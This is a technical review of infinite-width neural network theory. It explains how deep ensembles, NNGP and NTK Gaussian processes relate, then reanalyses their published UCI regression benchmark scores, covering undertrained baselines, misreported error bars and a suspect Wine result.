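We write $f_0$ for the function that one network computes before training, and $\mathbf{f}_0$ for its values at the training inputs. In this section, $K$ contains the NNGP kernel values among the training inputs, $\mathbf{k}_*$ contains those between the training inputs and the new input, and $k_{**}$ is the value at the new input. The corresponding NTK values are $\Theta$, $\mathbf{t}_*$ and $t_{**}$.

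Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out where training on squared error takes $f_0$. If the NTK is constant, the errors on the training rows obey a linear equation and decay exponentially:

$$\mathbf{f}_t - \mathbf{y} = e^{-\Theta t}\,(\mathbf{f}_0 - \mathbf{y}).$$

The learning rate only sets the unit of time. Each error moves the prediction at $x_*$ for as long as it lasts, and adding up these movements gives

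$$f_\infty(x_*) = f_0(x_*) + \mathbf{a}^\top(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{f}_0), \qquad \mathbf{a} = \Theta^{-1}\mathbf{t}_*.$$

A trained network is thus its own starting function plus a correction, which is a weighted sum of the errors that the starting function made on the training rows. The part $\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{y}$ is the same for every member of the ensemble. The rest, $f_0(x_*) - \mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{f}_0$, differs from member to member, and it is Gaussian because $f_0$ is a draw from a GP. Over random starts, the trained prediction therefore has

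$$\text{mean } \mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{y}, \qquad \text{variance } k_{**} - 2\,\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{k}_* + \mathbf{a}^\top K\,\mathbf{a}.$$

The mean is the ordinary GP regression formula with the NTK as kernel and no observation noise. The variance uses the NNGP kernel for the networks' functions at initialization and depends on the NTK through $\mathbf{a}$. It is zero at the training inputs, where every member fits its target exactly. It also does not depend on $\mathbf{y}$, so in this limit the disagreement between ensemble members has the same limitation as the error bars of a GP with fixed hyperparameters.

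To justify the constant kernel, Lee and colleagues replace the network with its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights around their initial values. This linearised model has a constant NTK by construction. They prove that if the learning rate is small enough and the limiting $\Theta$ is invertible, the real network's predictions differ from the linearised model's by at most order $1/\sqrt{n}$ throughout training, where $n$ is the width. They also trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 tanh units on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the outputs followed the formula closely throughout training, while the exact NNGP posterior was similar but visibly different.

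### Four limits compared

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) compares this result with the limits of three other procedures. Training only the last layer from random starts gives draws from the NNGP posterior. The method of randomised priors, which comes from reinforcement learning, adds separate random noise to each member's targets and penalises the network's parameters for moving away from their starting values. The paper's own method, NTKGP, changes the starting function so that the NTK becomes the prior kernel too. With observation noise, the weights become $\mathbf{a} = (\Theta+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{t}_*$, and the NNGP's weights are $\mathbf{b} = (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$.

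| Method | Layers that train | Noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ | Mean | Variance of the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP posterior | Last | Zero or positive | $\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{y}$ | $k_{**} - \mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{k}_*$ |
| Deep ensemble | All | Zero | $\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{y}$ | $k_{**} - 2\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{k}_* + \mathbf{a}^\top K\mathbf{a}$ |
| Randomised priors | All | Positive | $\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{y}$ | $k_{**} - 2\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{k}_* + \mathbf{a}^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)\mathbf{a}$ |
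| NTKGP | All | Zero or positive | $\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{y}$ | $t_{**} - \mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{t}_*$ |

He and colleagues prove that, without noise, the NNGP posterior has the smallest variance, the deep ensemble is in the middle and the NTKGP has the largest. With noise, the same order holds with randomised priors in place of the deep ensemble.

The ReLU network from the previous section, with one hidden layer, a weight variance of 2 and no biases, shows the sizes involved. Put one noise-free training point at $(1,0)$ and the test point at $(0,1)$. The NNGP kernel is 1 for each input with itself and $1/\pi$ between the two, while the NTK is 2 and $1/\pi$. The weights are then single numbers, $b = 1/\pi \approx 0.32$ and $a = 1/(2\pi) \approx 0.16$, and the variances at the test point are

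$$\begin{aligned}
\text{NNGP:}\quad & 1 - \tfrac{1}{\pi^2} \approx 0.90\\
\text{deep ensemble:}\quad & 1 - \tfrac{1}{\pi^2} + \tfrac{1}{4\pi^2} \approx 0.92\\
\text{NTKGP:}\quad & 2 - \tfrac{1}{2\pi^2} \approx 1.95.
\end{aligned}$$

The deep ensemble can never fall below the NNGP posterior, for a reason that is easiest to see as a guessing problem. A member's deviation from the ensemble mean, $f_0(x_*) - \mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{f}_0$, is the error one makes by guessing a random function's value at $x_*$ from its values at the training inputs, with weights $\mathbf{a}$. For functions drawn from the NNGP prior, the best possible weights are $\mathbf{b}$, and the NNGP posterior variance is the mean squared error of that best guess. Any other weights do worse, by exactly

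$$(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})^\top K\,(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}),$$

which cannot be negative because $K$ is a covariance matrix. In the example it is $0.16^2 \approx 0.025$. So the ensemble's extra spread comes from training that removes the random starting function less efficiently than Bayes' rule would under the same prior.

No other GP prior has this ensemble as its posterior on every possible training set. For the posterior means to equal $\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{y}$ on all of them, the prior kernel has to be a multiple of the NTK, and then the ensemble's variances would have to be the same multiple of the NTKGP's at every input. No single multiple fits, because the ratio is $0.92/1.95 \approx 0.47$ at $(0,1)$ and 0.5 at $(-1,0)$. The second input is opposite the training point, so both kernels between the two points are zero and the variances keep their prior values of 1 and 2. Lee and colleagues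 mention one likely exception, a network with the identity as its activation function and no biases, whose two kernels are proportional, but that network only computes linear functions.

The NTKGP's variance is much larger than the others, but most of the difference comes from the kernel's scale. Halving the NTK gives it the same prior variance as the NNGP and leaves the noise-free mean unchanged. The NTKGP's variance at the test point then drops to 0.97, compared with 0.90 and 0.92 for the other two. Under these settings, a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers has an NTK $L+1$ times as large as its NNGP kernel at any given input, so the gap in scale widens with depth. Fitting the kernel's overall scale to the data, for example by marginal likelihood, may remove most of the extra variance that the proved ordering seems to guarantee.

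### Adding the missing randomness

The last layer's contribution to the NTK $\Theta$ is the NNGP kernel $K$, which is also the covariance of a network's function at initialization. The earlier layers contribute the rest, $\Theta - K$. He et al. therefore add to each ensemble member a second random function $\delta$, which has covariance $\Theta - K$ and stays fixed during training.

To build $\delta$, they draw a second, independent set of weights $\theta^*$ and set its last layer to zero. They then compute how the network's output would change, to first order, if its initial weights $\theta_0$ moved in that direction:

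$$\delta(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot\theta^*.$$

This takes little extra compute, just one more derivative calculation per prediction. The sum $f + \delta$ starts as a draw from a GP whose kernel is the full NTK, and the NTK also determines how gradient descent changes $f$. Because the same kernel describes both initialization and training, each trained member is an exact draw from the NTKGP posterior in the infinite-width limit. The upper half of the ordering also follows, because $\delta$ is independent of $f_0$ and can only add variance. In the example, it adds 1.03 to the deep ensemble's variance of 0.92.

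Noisy targets need two more changes, both taken from randomised priors. One is the penalty on weights that move away from their starting values. In *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025) prove that adding $\tfrac12\beta\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ to the squared-error loss has the same effect on the mean as observation noise of variance $\beta$ in a GP with the NTK. They also prove that a wide network stays close to its linearisation under this penalty, which earlier work had assumed. They then describe a shifted network, which replaces the random starting function with a chosen prior mean, so that a single trained network gives the posterior mean. This network gives no variance, though, and they note that the spread of ordinary networks over random starts is still not a posterior covariance.

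The other change, adding separate noise to each member's targets, matters most near the data. With the same training point and a noise variance of 0.1, the function's variance at the training input is about 0.002 in the penalised ensemble if all members share the same target. The NNGP posterior variance there is 0.091, because one noisy observation cannot determine the function that precisely. Adding noise to the targets raises the ensemble's variance to 0.093.

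He et al. first tried their modified ensemble on a toy problem, $y = x\sin x$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 20 training points lay in two clusters, and each network had two hidden layers of 512 erf units. Only the modified ensemble reproduced the error bars of the exact NTKGP posterior. Deep ensembles, randomised priors and the exact NNGP posterior were all more confident, and overconfident away from the clusters.

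He and colleagues ran their large regression test on Flight Delays, a table of flights from 2008 in date order. They trained on the first 700,000 rows and tested on blocks of 100,000 rows, one starting right after the training data and the others at rows 2, 3, 4 and 5 million. The networks had a variance output, as in standard deep ensembles. On the first block, the NTKGP ensembles had a slightly worse NLL than standard deep ensembles. On later blocks, where the data had drifted further from the training period, their NLL was better. Among the test rows on which each method was most confident, the NTKGP ensembles also had the lower RMSE at every confidence threshold.

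The image results were mixed. On handwritten digits, ten-member NTKGP ensembles made about 0.2% more errors than the baselines, but they were much less confident about pictures of letters from an unfamiliar dataset. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were shown house numbers, the methods did not clearly differ. He et al. also report that in classification the scale of the NTK relative to the labels can determine the balance between familiar and unfamiliar data, which fits the arithmetic above.

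This is reasonable evidence that the construction works as designed. It is weaker evidence that the gain on Flight Delays came from a Bayesian posterior, because almost any method of widening the error bars improves NLL when the test data drift away from the training data. Flight Delays also has 700,000 training rows, far more than Boston Housing, so the result may not apply to small datasets.

### A prior learned from the data

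The argument against a Bayesian reading assumes that the prior is chosen before seeing the data. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) drops that assumption. Empirical Bayes means fitting the prior to the data, and choosing a GP's length-scale by marginal likelihood is a mild case. The paper lets the prior over weights be any distribution.

The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so it is highest when the prior puts all its probability on weights that maximise the likelihood. The likelihood is the same for all such weights, so the posterior equals the prior. If each of the $M$ trained networks in an ensemble reaches the maximum likelihood, a prior with probability $1/M$ on each of them maximises the marginal likelihood, and the average of their predictive distributions is exactly the posterior predictive distribution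 under that prior.

The proof is correct, but it gives little evidence about the quality of the error bars. A prior with all its probability on one trained network is just as optimal, so by this standard a single network with no epistemic uncertainty is just as Bayesian as an ensemble of five. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that marginal likelihood does not select among the optimal priors and that such priors are arguably too strong, since they make the inference trivial. The proof also requires the likelihood to have a maximum. If a network with a variance output can fit its training rows exactly, the likelihood has no maximum unless something like Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' minimum variance keeps the predicted noise away from zero.

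There is a looser argument for a fixed prior, which Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues attribute to Wilson and Izmailov (2020). Under the usual Gaussian priors, most of a BNN's posterior probability should lie near weights that fit the data well, so independently trained networks are roughly samples from the posterior. The approximation is plausible, and the 0.90 and 0.92 above illustrate how close it can be. But nothing guarantees that training reaches different regions in proportion to their posterior probability.

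### Disagreement without targets

Random network distillation flags unfamiliar inputs. It trains a predictor network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network at the training inputs, then measures how unfamiliar a new input is by the difference between the two networks' outputs there. The method does not use the observed targets.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for infinitely wide networks of the same architecture, half the expected squared gap between the trained network and the random network it copies equals the variance of a deep ensemble. The gap begins as the difference between two independent draws from the NNGP prior, which has twice the variance of one draw, and training then corrects it with the same weights $\mathbf{a}$. In the worked example, the expected squared gap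 would be 1.85. If $\delta$ replaces the random network as the target, the expected squared gap equals the NTKGP's posterior variance instead. In a small simulation with ten training points, the distillation errors and the ensemble variances grew closer as the networks widened, for both versions.

The equivalence shows that disagreement among the members of an infinitely wide ensemble trained on squared error does not depend on the house prices.

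### One larger network instead

In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) question whether ensembles offer anything that a single larger network does not. They study random-feature models, in which the hidden layer is random and fixed, and only the output weights are trained. They focus on the overparameterised case, where the number of random features $D$ exceeds the number of training rows $N$ and each model can fit every row exactly.

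Under mild conditions on the features, they prove that the average of infinitely many such models equals, at every input, a single model with infinitely many features. With a small penalty on the weights, the two are nearly equal. Under a fixed budget, their theory and simulations indicate that $M$ models with $D$ features each have about the same error as one model with $MD$ features. They found a similar pattern for fully trained networks on 12,000 rows of California Housing, where ensembles of three-layer networks with 256 units per layer performed about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters.

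Since the average member equals the infinitely wide model, the variance among members is the expected squared change in prediction from going to infinite width. Dern and colleagues argue that this is a measure of sensitivity to capacity, and in general not of Bayesian uncertainty. For Gaussian features it happens to be both:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\mathbf{y}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{D-N-1}\,\big(k_{**} - \mathbf{k}_*^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*\big),$$

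where $k$ is the kernel of the random features. The second factor is the GP posterior variance, and the first is the same at every input. With ReLU features the proportionality breaks down. In a test with six training points and 200 features, the ensemble variance and the GP posterior variance had clearly different shapes.

This variance vanishes as $D$ grows, whereas the members of Lee and colleagues' ensembles still disagree at infinite width. The results differ because the models are initialized differently. Dern and colleagues start the output weights at zero, so every model begins as the zero function and only the random features differ. In Lee and colleagues' limit, the individual features no longer matter, and all the disagreement comes from the random starting functions. An ordinary deep ensemble of finite width has both sources of variance, so neither result fully describes its variance.

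### Five networks with fifty units

The usual deep ensemble on the UCI regression tables, five small networks trained on NLL, departs from the infinite-width theory in several places.

The loss is the most basic difference. NLL divides each row's squared error by the variance the network predicts for that row, and that variance changes during training. He et al. point out that known noise variances would not be a problem, because rescaling each row recovers squared error. Learned variances make the training equation nonlinear, so the members' disagreement can depend on the targets. The squared-error limit corresponds more closely to the disagreement-only shortcut, which had a very poor NLL on Boston Housing.

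Classification has a similar problem. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is lowest when the network assigns probability 1 to every training label, which requires infinitely large outputs. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer network to separate odd from even handwritten digits and saw its NTK grow without settling. They prove that the kernel stays constant in the wide limit if training uses either the penalty on moving away from the starting weights or softened targets, whose probabilities are never exactly zero. In the experiment, the penalty held the kernel almost constant, while softened targets let it move noticeably before it settled. Even with a constant kernel, the ensemble is not a Bayesian posterior. When the starting functions have the NTK as their covariance, the ensemble's approximate variance is at most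 that of the Laplace approximation, a standard Gaussian approximation to the posterior.

Fifty units are also far too few to assume a fixed kernel. On Concrete Strength, a network with 50 hidden units and two outputs has 552 weights and biases for 927 training rows. It cannot in general fit every row, and its NTK matrix for the mean output is singular, so the inverse in $\mathbf{a} = \Theta^{-1}\mathbf{t}_*$ does not exist. Dern and colleagues' equivalence does not apply either, because it needs more features than rows and even Yacht has 277 training rows. With fewer features than rows, averaging random-feature models acts as regularisation and can improve predictions in a way that widening a single model does not, so Dern and colleagues' case against ensembles is weakest on this benchmark.

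Finally, the limits describe ensembles with infinitely many members. Zanger and colleagues show that in the wide limit the sample variance of $M$ members, with $M-1$ as the divisor, is the true variance times a chi-squared variable with $M-1$ degrees of freedom, divided by $M-1$. With five members, the estimate falls between 0.18 and 2.4 times the true variance 90% of the time. The epistemic standard deviation at a given house may therefore be less than half its true value, or about 1.5 times it, because of the random initializations alone. This error is far larger than the difference between 0.90 and 0.92.

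## Which gives better predictions and error bars on the UCI regression datasets?

Infinite-width GPs had smaller prediction errors than the original deep ensembles on nearly all of these datasets, but ensembles trained in 2026 have narrowed or closed that gap on most of them. The ranking on negative log-likelihood (NLL), which also depends on the error bars, varies by dataset and by GP study. Adlam and colleagues published the fullest comparison, but they ran only the GPs and took the ensemble scores from the 2016 deep ensembles paper.

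### The 2020 comparison

Adlam and colleagues split each of eight datasets 80/10/10 into training, validation and test rows, and did this 20 times. For the NNGP, they searched the grid described earlier, which has 2,160 combinations of kernel settings and noise levels. They also ran a GP with the squared exponential (radial basis function, or RBF) kernel, $\beta\exp(-\gamma|x-x'|^2)$, and tried nine values of $\gamma$, seven of $\beta$ and the same 20 noise levels. The table gives their scores for both GPs and the deep ensemble, with the ± values as printed. Lower scores are better.

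| Dataset | RMSE, NNGP | RMSE, RBF GP | RMSE, ensemble | NLL, NNGP | NLL, RBF GP | NLL, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.07 ± 0.24 | 3.24 ± 0.21 | 3.28 ± 1.00 | 2.65 ± 0.13 | 2.63 ± 0.09 | 2.41 ± 0.25 |
| Concrete | 5.25 ± 0.20 | 5.63 ± 0.24 | 6.03 ± 0.58 | 3.19 ± 0.05 | 3.52 ± 0.11 | 3.06 ± 0.18 |
| Energy | 0.57 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 2.09 ± 0.29 | 1.01 ± 0.04 | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 1.38 ± 0.22 |
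| Kin8nm | 0.07 ± 0.00 | 0.07 ± 0.00 | 0.09 ± 0.00 | −1.15 ± 0.01 | −1.11 ± 0.01 | −1.20 ± 0.02 |
| Naval | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −10.01 ± 0.01 | −10.07 ± 0.01 | −5.63 ± 0.05 |
| Power | 3.61 ± 0.04 | 3.82 ± 0.04 | 4.11 ± 0.17 | 2.77 ± 0.02 | 2.94 ± 0.01 | 2.79 ± 0.04 |
| Wine | 0.57 ± 0.01 | 0.64 ± 0.01 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | −0.98 ± 0.06 | −0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.94 ± 0.12 |
| Yacht | 0.41 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.07 | 1.58 ± 0.48 | 1.07 ± 0.27 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 1.18 ± 0.21 |

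On RMSE, the NNGP beats the ensemble on seven datasets and ties on Naval only because the scores are rounded to two decimals. The NNGP's NLL on Naval is near −10, which requires typical predicted standard deviations of about 0.00001 or 0.00002, so its errors there are probably far smaller than the ensemble's. On NLL, the NNGP wins on five datasets and loses on Boston, Concrete and Kin8nm.

The RBF GP also does well against the ensemble, with lower RMSE on six tables and a tie on the other two. Its NLL is better on four tables and worse on four. Most of the GPs' advantage in accuracy therefore has little to do with neural networks, and any GP with a sensible kernel and an exact solution might have had it.

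The NNGP has lower RMSE than the RBF GP on five datasets, higher on one, and the same on two. Each has the lower NLL on four. The NNGP's clearest gains in accuracy are on Power and Yacht (and on Wine, whose scores are suspect for reasons given below), while the RBF GP is clearly more accurate on Energy. Even these differences may partly reflect the hyperparameter search, which tried 108 kernels for the NNGP and 63 for the RBF GP. Consecutive values of $\gamma$ also differed by a factor of ten, so the best length-scale could easily lie between two candidates. Adlam and colleagues also tried the NTK as the GP's kernel and report broadly similar results.

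### Smaller errors, less flexible error bars

On Boston, Concrete and Kin8nm, the NNGP has the smaller errors but the worse NLL. The reason becomes clear from the best NLL that a model can reach if its predicted standard deviation is the same at every row. For a given RMSE, that best value occurs when the standard deviation equals the RMSE, and it is

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi) + \log(\text{RMSE}) + \tfrac12 \approx 1.42 + \log(\text{RMSE}).$$

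A model can go below this floor only by predicting wider error bars where its errors are larger. Applying the formula to an RMSE averaged over splits introduces an error that is small compared with the gaps here.

On Boston, the ensemble's RMSE of 3.28 gives an NLL floor of 2.61, and its NLL is 2.41. On Concrete, the floor is 3.22 and the NLL is 3.06. The ensemble's NLL is below its floor on all seven datasets where the RMSE is not rounded to zero, by 0.7 or more on Energy and Yacht. The NNGP's NLL is above its floor on all of those seven except Wine, by about 0.1 on most and by 0.54 on Yacht.

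The 2016 ensemble made larger errors than the GP but predicted better where they would occur. This fits the design of the two methods, since the ensemble can predict a different noise level for each row, while the GP uses the same level for all of them.

A coarse search over noise levels may also have worsened the GPs' NLL. The 20 levels cover ten orders of magnitude, so each standard deviation is about 3.4 times the one before. If noise dominates the error and the ideal value falls at the worst place between two candidates, using the better candidate raises NLL by about 0.34. That is more than the NNGP trails the ensemble by on any of the three datasets where it loses.

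### The ensemble's scores are old ones

All 16 ensemble scores in the table, including their ± values, are identical to those Lakshminarayanan and colleagues published in 2016. Those networks trained for only 40 passes through the data. At the paper's default batch size of 100, a network got three weight updates per pass on Yacht, or 120 in total, compared with more than 4,000 on Naval. The networks for the small datasets may well have been badly undertrained. The ensemble's RMSE on Energy and Yacht is about four times the NNGP's, which is consistent with undertraining.

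The ensemble had one advantage in that it trained on 90% of the rows, while the GPs trained on 80% and used another 10% to choose hyperparameters. On Yacht, the ensemble had about 277 training rows and the GPs about 246. The extra data seems unlikely to make up for the ensemble's short training.

Results for Monte Carlo dropout, a related method, show how much training can matter. The method switches off hidden units at random during both training and prediction, and treats the spread of its predictions as epistemic uncertainty. In *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) noticed that several newer methods had been trained to convergence but compared with baselines from the 40-pass setting. They reran dropout with the same small networks for 4,000 passes. In another version, they also chose the dropout rate and noise level by grid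 search, using 20% of the training rows for validation.

Longer training cut dropout's RMSE on Energy from 1.66 to 1.08, and adding the grid search cut it to 0.54. Its NLL fell from 1.99 to 1.72 and then to 1.21. On Yacht, the same two changes cut RMSE from 1.11 to 0.70 and then to 0.67, and NLL from 1.55 to 1.38 and then to 1.25. Results barely changed on the noisier datasets, where NLL stayed at 2.80 on Power and 0.93 on Wine, because a network of this size had already learned about as much as it could from those data in forty passes.

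These changes altered the ranking of methods. In the 2016 table, ensembles had better NLL than dropout on six of the eight datasets considered here. Compared with tuned dropout, the same ensemble scores are better on four datasets and worse on four.

Adlam and colleagues used the tuned dropout scores in their table and cite Mukhoti and colleagues for the practice of tuning on a validation set. But they left the ensemble at its 2016 values, so it is the only method in their comparison that had neither longer training nor a search over settings. Mukhoti and colleagues did not retrain ensembles, so the gains for dropout may not carry over. Still, a network that has not finished learning on the Energy dataset is likely to improve with more passes through the data, with or without dropout.

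### The ± values do not all mean the same thing

Adlam and colleagues describe every ± in their table as the standard error of the mean over 20 splits, but this is almost certainly wrong for the ensemble. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do not define their ± values, but they also list dropout, with an RMSE of 2.97 ± 0.85 on Boston. Mukhoti and colleagues give the same result as 2.97 ± 0.19 and call the 0.19 a standard error. The standard error over 20 splits is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{20}$, and $0.85/\sqrt{20} = 0.19$. The same conversion works for Concrete (0.53 and 0.12), Energy (0.19 and 0.04) and Power (0.18 and 0.04). The 2016 dropout values are therefore standard deviations, and the ensemble's values, which are of similar size, must be too.

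On Concrete, the NNGP's RMSE is lower by 0.78. With the standard errors as printed, that is 1.3 times the combined standard error, which could easily be chance. Correcting the ensemble's standard error from 0.58 to 0.13 raises the ratio to more than three, so the difference looks real. On Boston, the correction reduces the ensemble's standard error from 1.00 to 0.22, but the NNGP's advantage of 0.21 could still easily be chance.

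On the corrected NLL values, the NNGP is clearly better on Energy, Naval and Wine, and the ensemble is clearly better on Kin8nm, where its lead is only 0.05 but both standard errors are tiny. The ensemble's lead on Concrete is borderline, at about two combined standard errors. Boston, Power and Yacht are too close to call. These comparisons slightly overstate how clear the differences are, because the 20 training sets share most of their rows and so the scores are not independent.

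On Yacht, the standard error of the NNGP's NLL is 0.27, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 between splits, although its RMSE hardly varies. A few splits probably had very poor NLLs because of one or two rows with errors many times larger than predicted. Tuning used only 31 validation rows, so it likely chose some overconfident settings.

### The impossible-looking score on Wine

On Wine, the NNGP has an NLL of −0.98 and an RMSE of 0.57. With constant error bars, the lowest possible NLL at that RMSE is 0.86. The RBF GP has an NLL of −0.78, and the corresponding minimum is 0.97. Every other method in the table has an NLL between 0.93 and 0.97. For the NNGP to reach −0.98 with well-matched error bars, its predicted standard deviations would need a geometric mean of about 0.09, less than a sixth of its RMSE. Adlam and colleagues do not comment on this.

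A sign error does not explain the discrepancy. Reversing the signs would give the RBF GP an NLL of 0.78, still 0.19 below its floor, whereas no other method in the table is more than 0.04 below its floor.

A better explanation is that wine quality is a whole-number grade and some rows may be exact copies of others. If one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set, a GP with almost no observation noise predicts the test grade almost perfectly, with a tiny error bar. Probability density has no upper limit, so such a row can raise the score enormously.

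Copied rows could explain both the NNGP's RMSE of 0.57 and its NLL of −0.98. Suppose a share $p$ of the test rows have a copy in the training set and the NNGP predicts them exactly, while its RMSE on the rest is 0.64, like that of most other methods. The overall RMSE is then $0.64\sqrt{1-p}$, which equals 0.57 if $p$ is about 21%. If the other 79% of rows have an NLL of 0.97, the copied rows need an average of about −8.5 to bring the overall NLL down to −0.98. For exact predictions, this takes a standard deviation of roughly 0.0001 of a grade. The noise grid extends down to $10^{-6}$, so the search could have found such a setting. Validation would also have favored it, because the validation rows would include copies too.

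Whole-number grades are not enough without the copies, because a GP's prediction for a new wine is a weighted sum of training grades and will almost never land within 0.0001 of a whole number. They do make it more likely that copies have the same grade. If two identical wines had grades one point apart, a standard deviation of 0.0001 would give the test row an NLL of about 50 million. One such pair in any of the 20 test sets would have made the average NLL enormous, so the explanation holds only if all the copies have matching grades.

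The RBF GP is also consistent with this, though less neatly, because it has the same kind of bonus without the lower RMSE. That could happen if a nearly noise-free GP follows the scatter in the training grades and predicts ordinary new wines poorly, with an RMSE of about 0.72.

*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) reports independent results on the same benchmark for a similar model, a GP with the kernel of a ReLU network. On Wine, with an estimated noise variance of 0.5, the GP's NLL was 0.92 ± 0.01, in line with the other methods. On Naval, with an estimated noise variance of $10^{-7}$, its NLL was −10.05. So the extreme Naval score is reproducible, and the extreme Wine score disappears when the model assumes a realistic amount of noise.

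The duplicate explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Counting the copies in each split and rescoring the GPs without them would confirm it or rule it out. Until then, neither the −0.98 nor the 0.57 should count as evidence about predictions for a wine not already in the table. Without Wine, the NNGP's lead over the 2016 ensemble on NLL shrinks to four tables against three, and the RBF GP leads the NNGP by the same margin.

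### Ensembles trained again

Two later studies trained new deep ensembles. Lafage and colleagues used five networks with 50 hidden units each, tested them on Boston and Concrete only, and averaged the results over five runs. The ensemble's RMSE was 2.04 on Boston and 5.67 on Concrete. Every method in their table scored far below the 3.28 reported for Boston in 2016. A single network trained on squared error had an RMSE of 2.23, and the worst method had 2.49. Since all the methods improved so much, the most likely cause is that the test rows were easier.

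The NLLs that Lafage and colleagues report (−0.139 and 0.093) are "rescaled", so they are comparable only within the study. Averaging five networks, rather than using a single network with a variance output, improved NLL by only 0.005 on Boston and by 0.041 on Concrete. Quantile calibration error, which measures how far stated quantiles are from observed frequencies, got worse on Boston (from 0.051 to 0.071) and slightly better on Concrete (from 0.022 to 0.018). The single network without a variance output had the lowest RMSE on Concrete, 5.28. Lafage and colleagues suggest that learning the mean and variance together can harm the mean, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave a similar reason for their weaker RMSEs.

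The more useful study is *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (November 2026), in which Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues tested a new kind of BNN layer against baselines that included a five-member deep ensemble. They used 20 random 90/10 splits of all eight tables and reported standard errors. Their networks have two hidden layers of 50 units instead of one. The ensemble had the best average rank on NLL of the eight methods, 2.63 against 2.75 for their own method.

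The next table sets its NLLs beside the earlier ones, together with both sets of scores for GPs with network kernels.

| Dataset | Ensemble, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | Ensemble, Thompson and colleagues | NNGP, Adlam and colleagues | ReLU GP, *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.41 | 2.68 | 2.65 | 2.45 |
| Concrete | 3.06 | 3.03 | 3.19 | 2.96 |
| Energy | 1.38 | 0.38 | 1.01 | 0.86 |
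| Kin8nm | −1.20 | −1.34 | −1.15 | −1.22 |
| Naval | −5.63 | −6.96 | −10.01 | −10.05 |
| Power | 2.79 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 2.80 |
| Wine | 0.94 | 1.58 | −0.98 | 0.92 |
| Yacht | 1.18 | −0.04 | 1.07 | 0.49 |

The ensemble's results have improved substantially since 2016 on Energy and Yacht, as one would expect. On Energy, its NLL fell by a full point and its RMSE fell from 2.09 to 0.39. On Yacht, its NLL fell by 1.22 and its RMSE fell from 1.58 to 0.93. Thompson and colleagues also used an extra hidden layer, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better training.

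*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* offers a different reason for the 2016 ensemble's weakness on these datasets. It proposes anchored ensembles, which penalize networks for moving away from random draws from the prior. These beat the 2016 ensemble on Energy, Naval and Yacht, which have almost no noise, and the paper suggests this is because they better model the uncertainty between data points. But the ordinary ensemble of 2026 now beats them on Energy (0.38 against 0.96) and Yacht (−0.04 against 0.37), and is close on Naval (−6.96 against −7.17). Poorly fitted networks in the 2016 ensemble are a simpler explanation for much of the original gap.

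The new ensemble did worse than the old one on Boston and Wine. On Wine its RMSE was 0.64, the same as in 2016, so the change from 0.94 to 1.58 comes entirely from worse error bars. The other seven methods in the study all scored between 0.93 and 1.00. The ensemble's standard error was 0.46, which again suggests a few very bad splits. A single row can ruin a split. If the ensemble predicts a standard deviation of 0.05 and misses the grade by one point, that row alone adds about 1.2 to the average over 160 test rows. The likely cause is overfitted variances, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had listed as a risk.

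### A recount

The 2026 ensemble has a better NLL than the 2020 NNGP on five datasets (Concrete, Energy, Kin8nm, Power and Yacht) and a worse one on three, the reverse of the original result. The NNGP is better on Boston, Wine and Naval, but its lead on Boston is only 0.03 and its lead on Wine depends on the suspect score, so Naval is its only clear win.

On RMSE, the NNGP's lead shrinks from seven wins and a tie to four wins, two losses and two ties. It still wins on Boston, Power, Wine and Yacht, but loses on Concrete (5.25 against 4.94) and Energy (0.57 against 0.39). Kin8nm and Naval are tied to two decimal places.

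RMSE and NLL give the most sharply conflicting rankings on Yacht. The ensemble's RMSE is more than twice the NNGP's (0.93 against 0.41), yet its NLL is better by 1.11. With constant error bars, the best possible NLL at an RMSE of 0.93 would be 1.35. The ensemble reached −0.04, so its large errors must be concentrated in rows where it predicted a large variance. The NNGP would be the better choice for point predictions on new hulls, but the ensemble might be better for identifying which predictions to distrust.

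The recount is still inconclusive because the scores come from different studies with different splits. Mukhoti and colleagues and Thompson and colleagues both ran dropout, which gives an idea of how much this matters. Its NLL was 2.40 in one study and 2.59 in the other on Boston, 1.25 and 1.62 on Yacht, and −4.45 and −5.33 on Naval. On the other five datasets, the two studies' scores agree to within about 0.05. The studies used different numbers of hidden layers, and their splits and tuning may also have differed.

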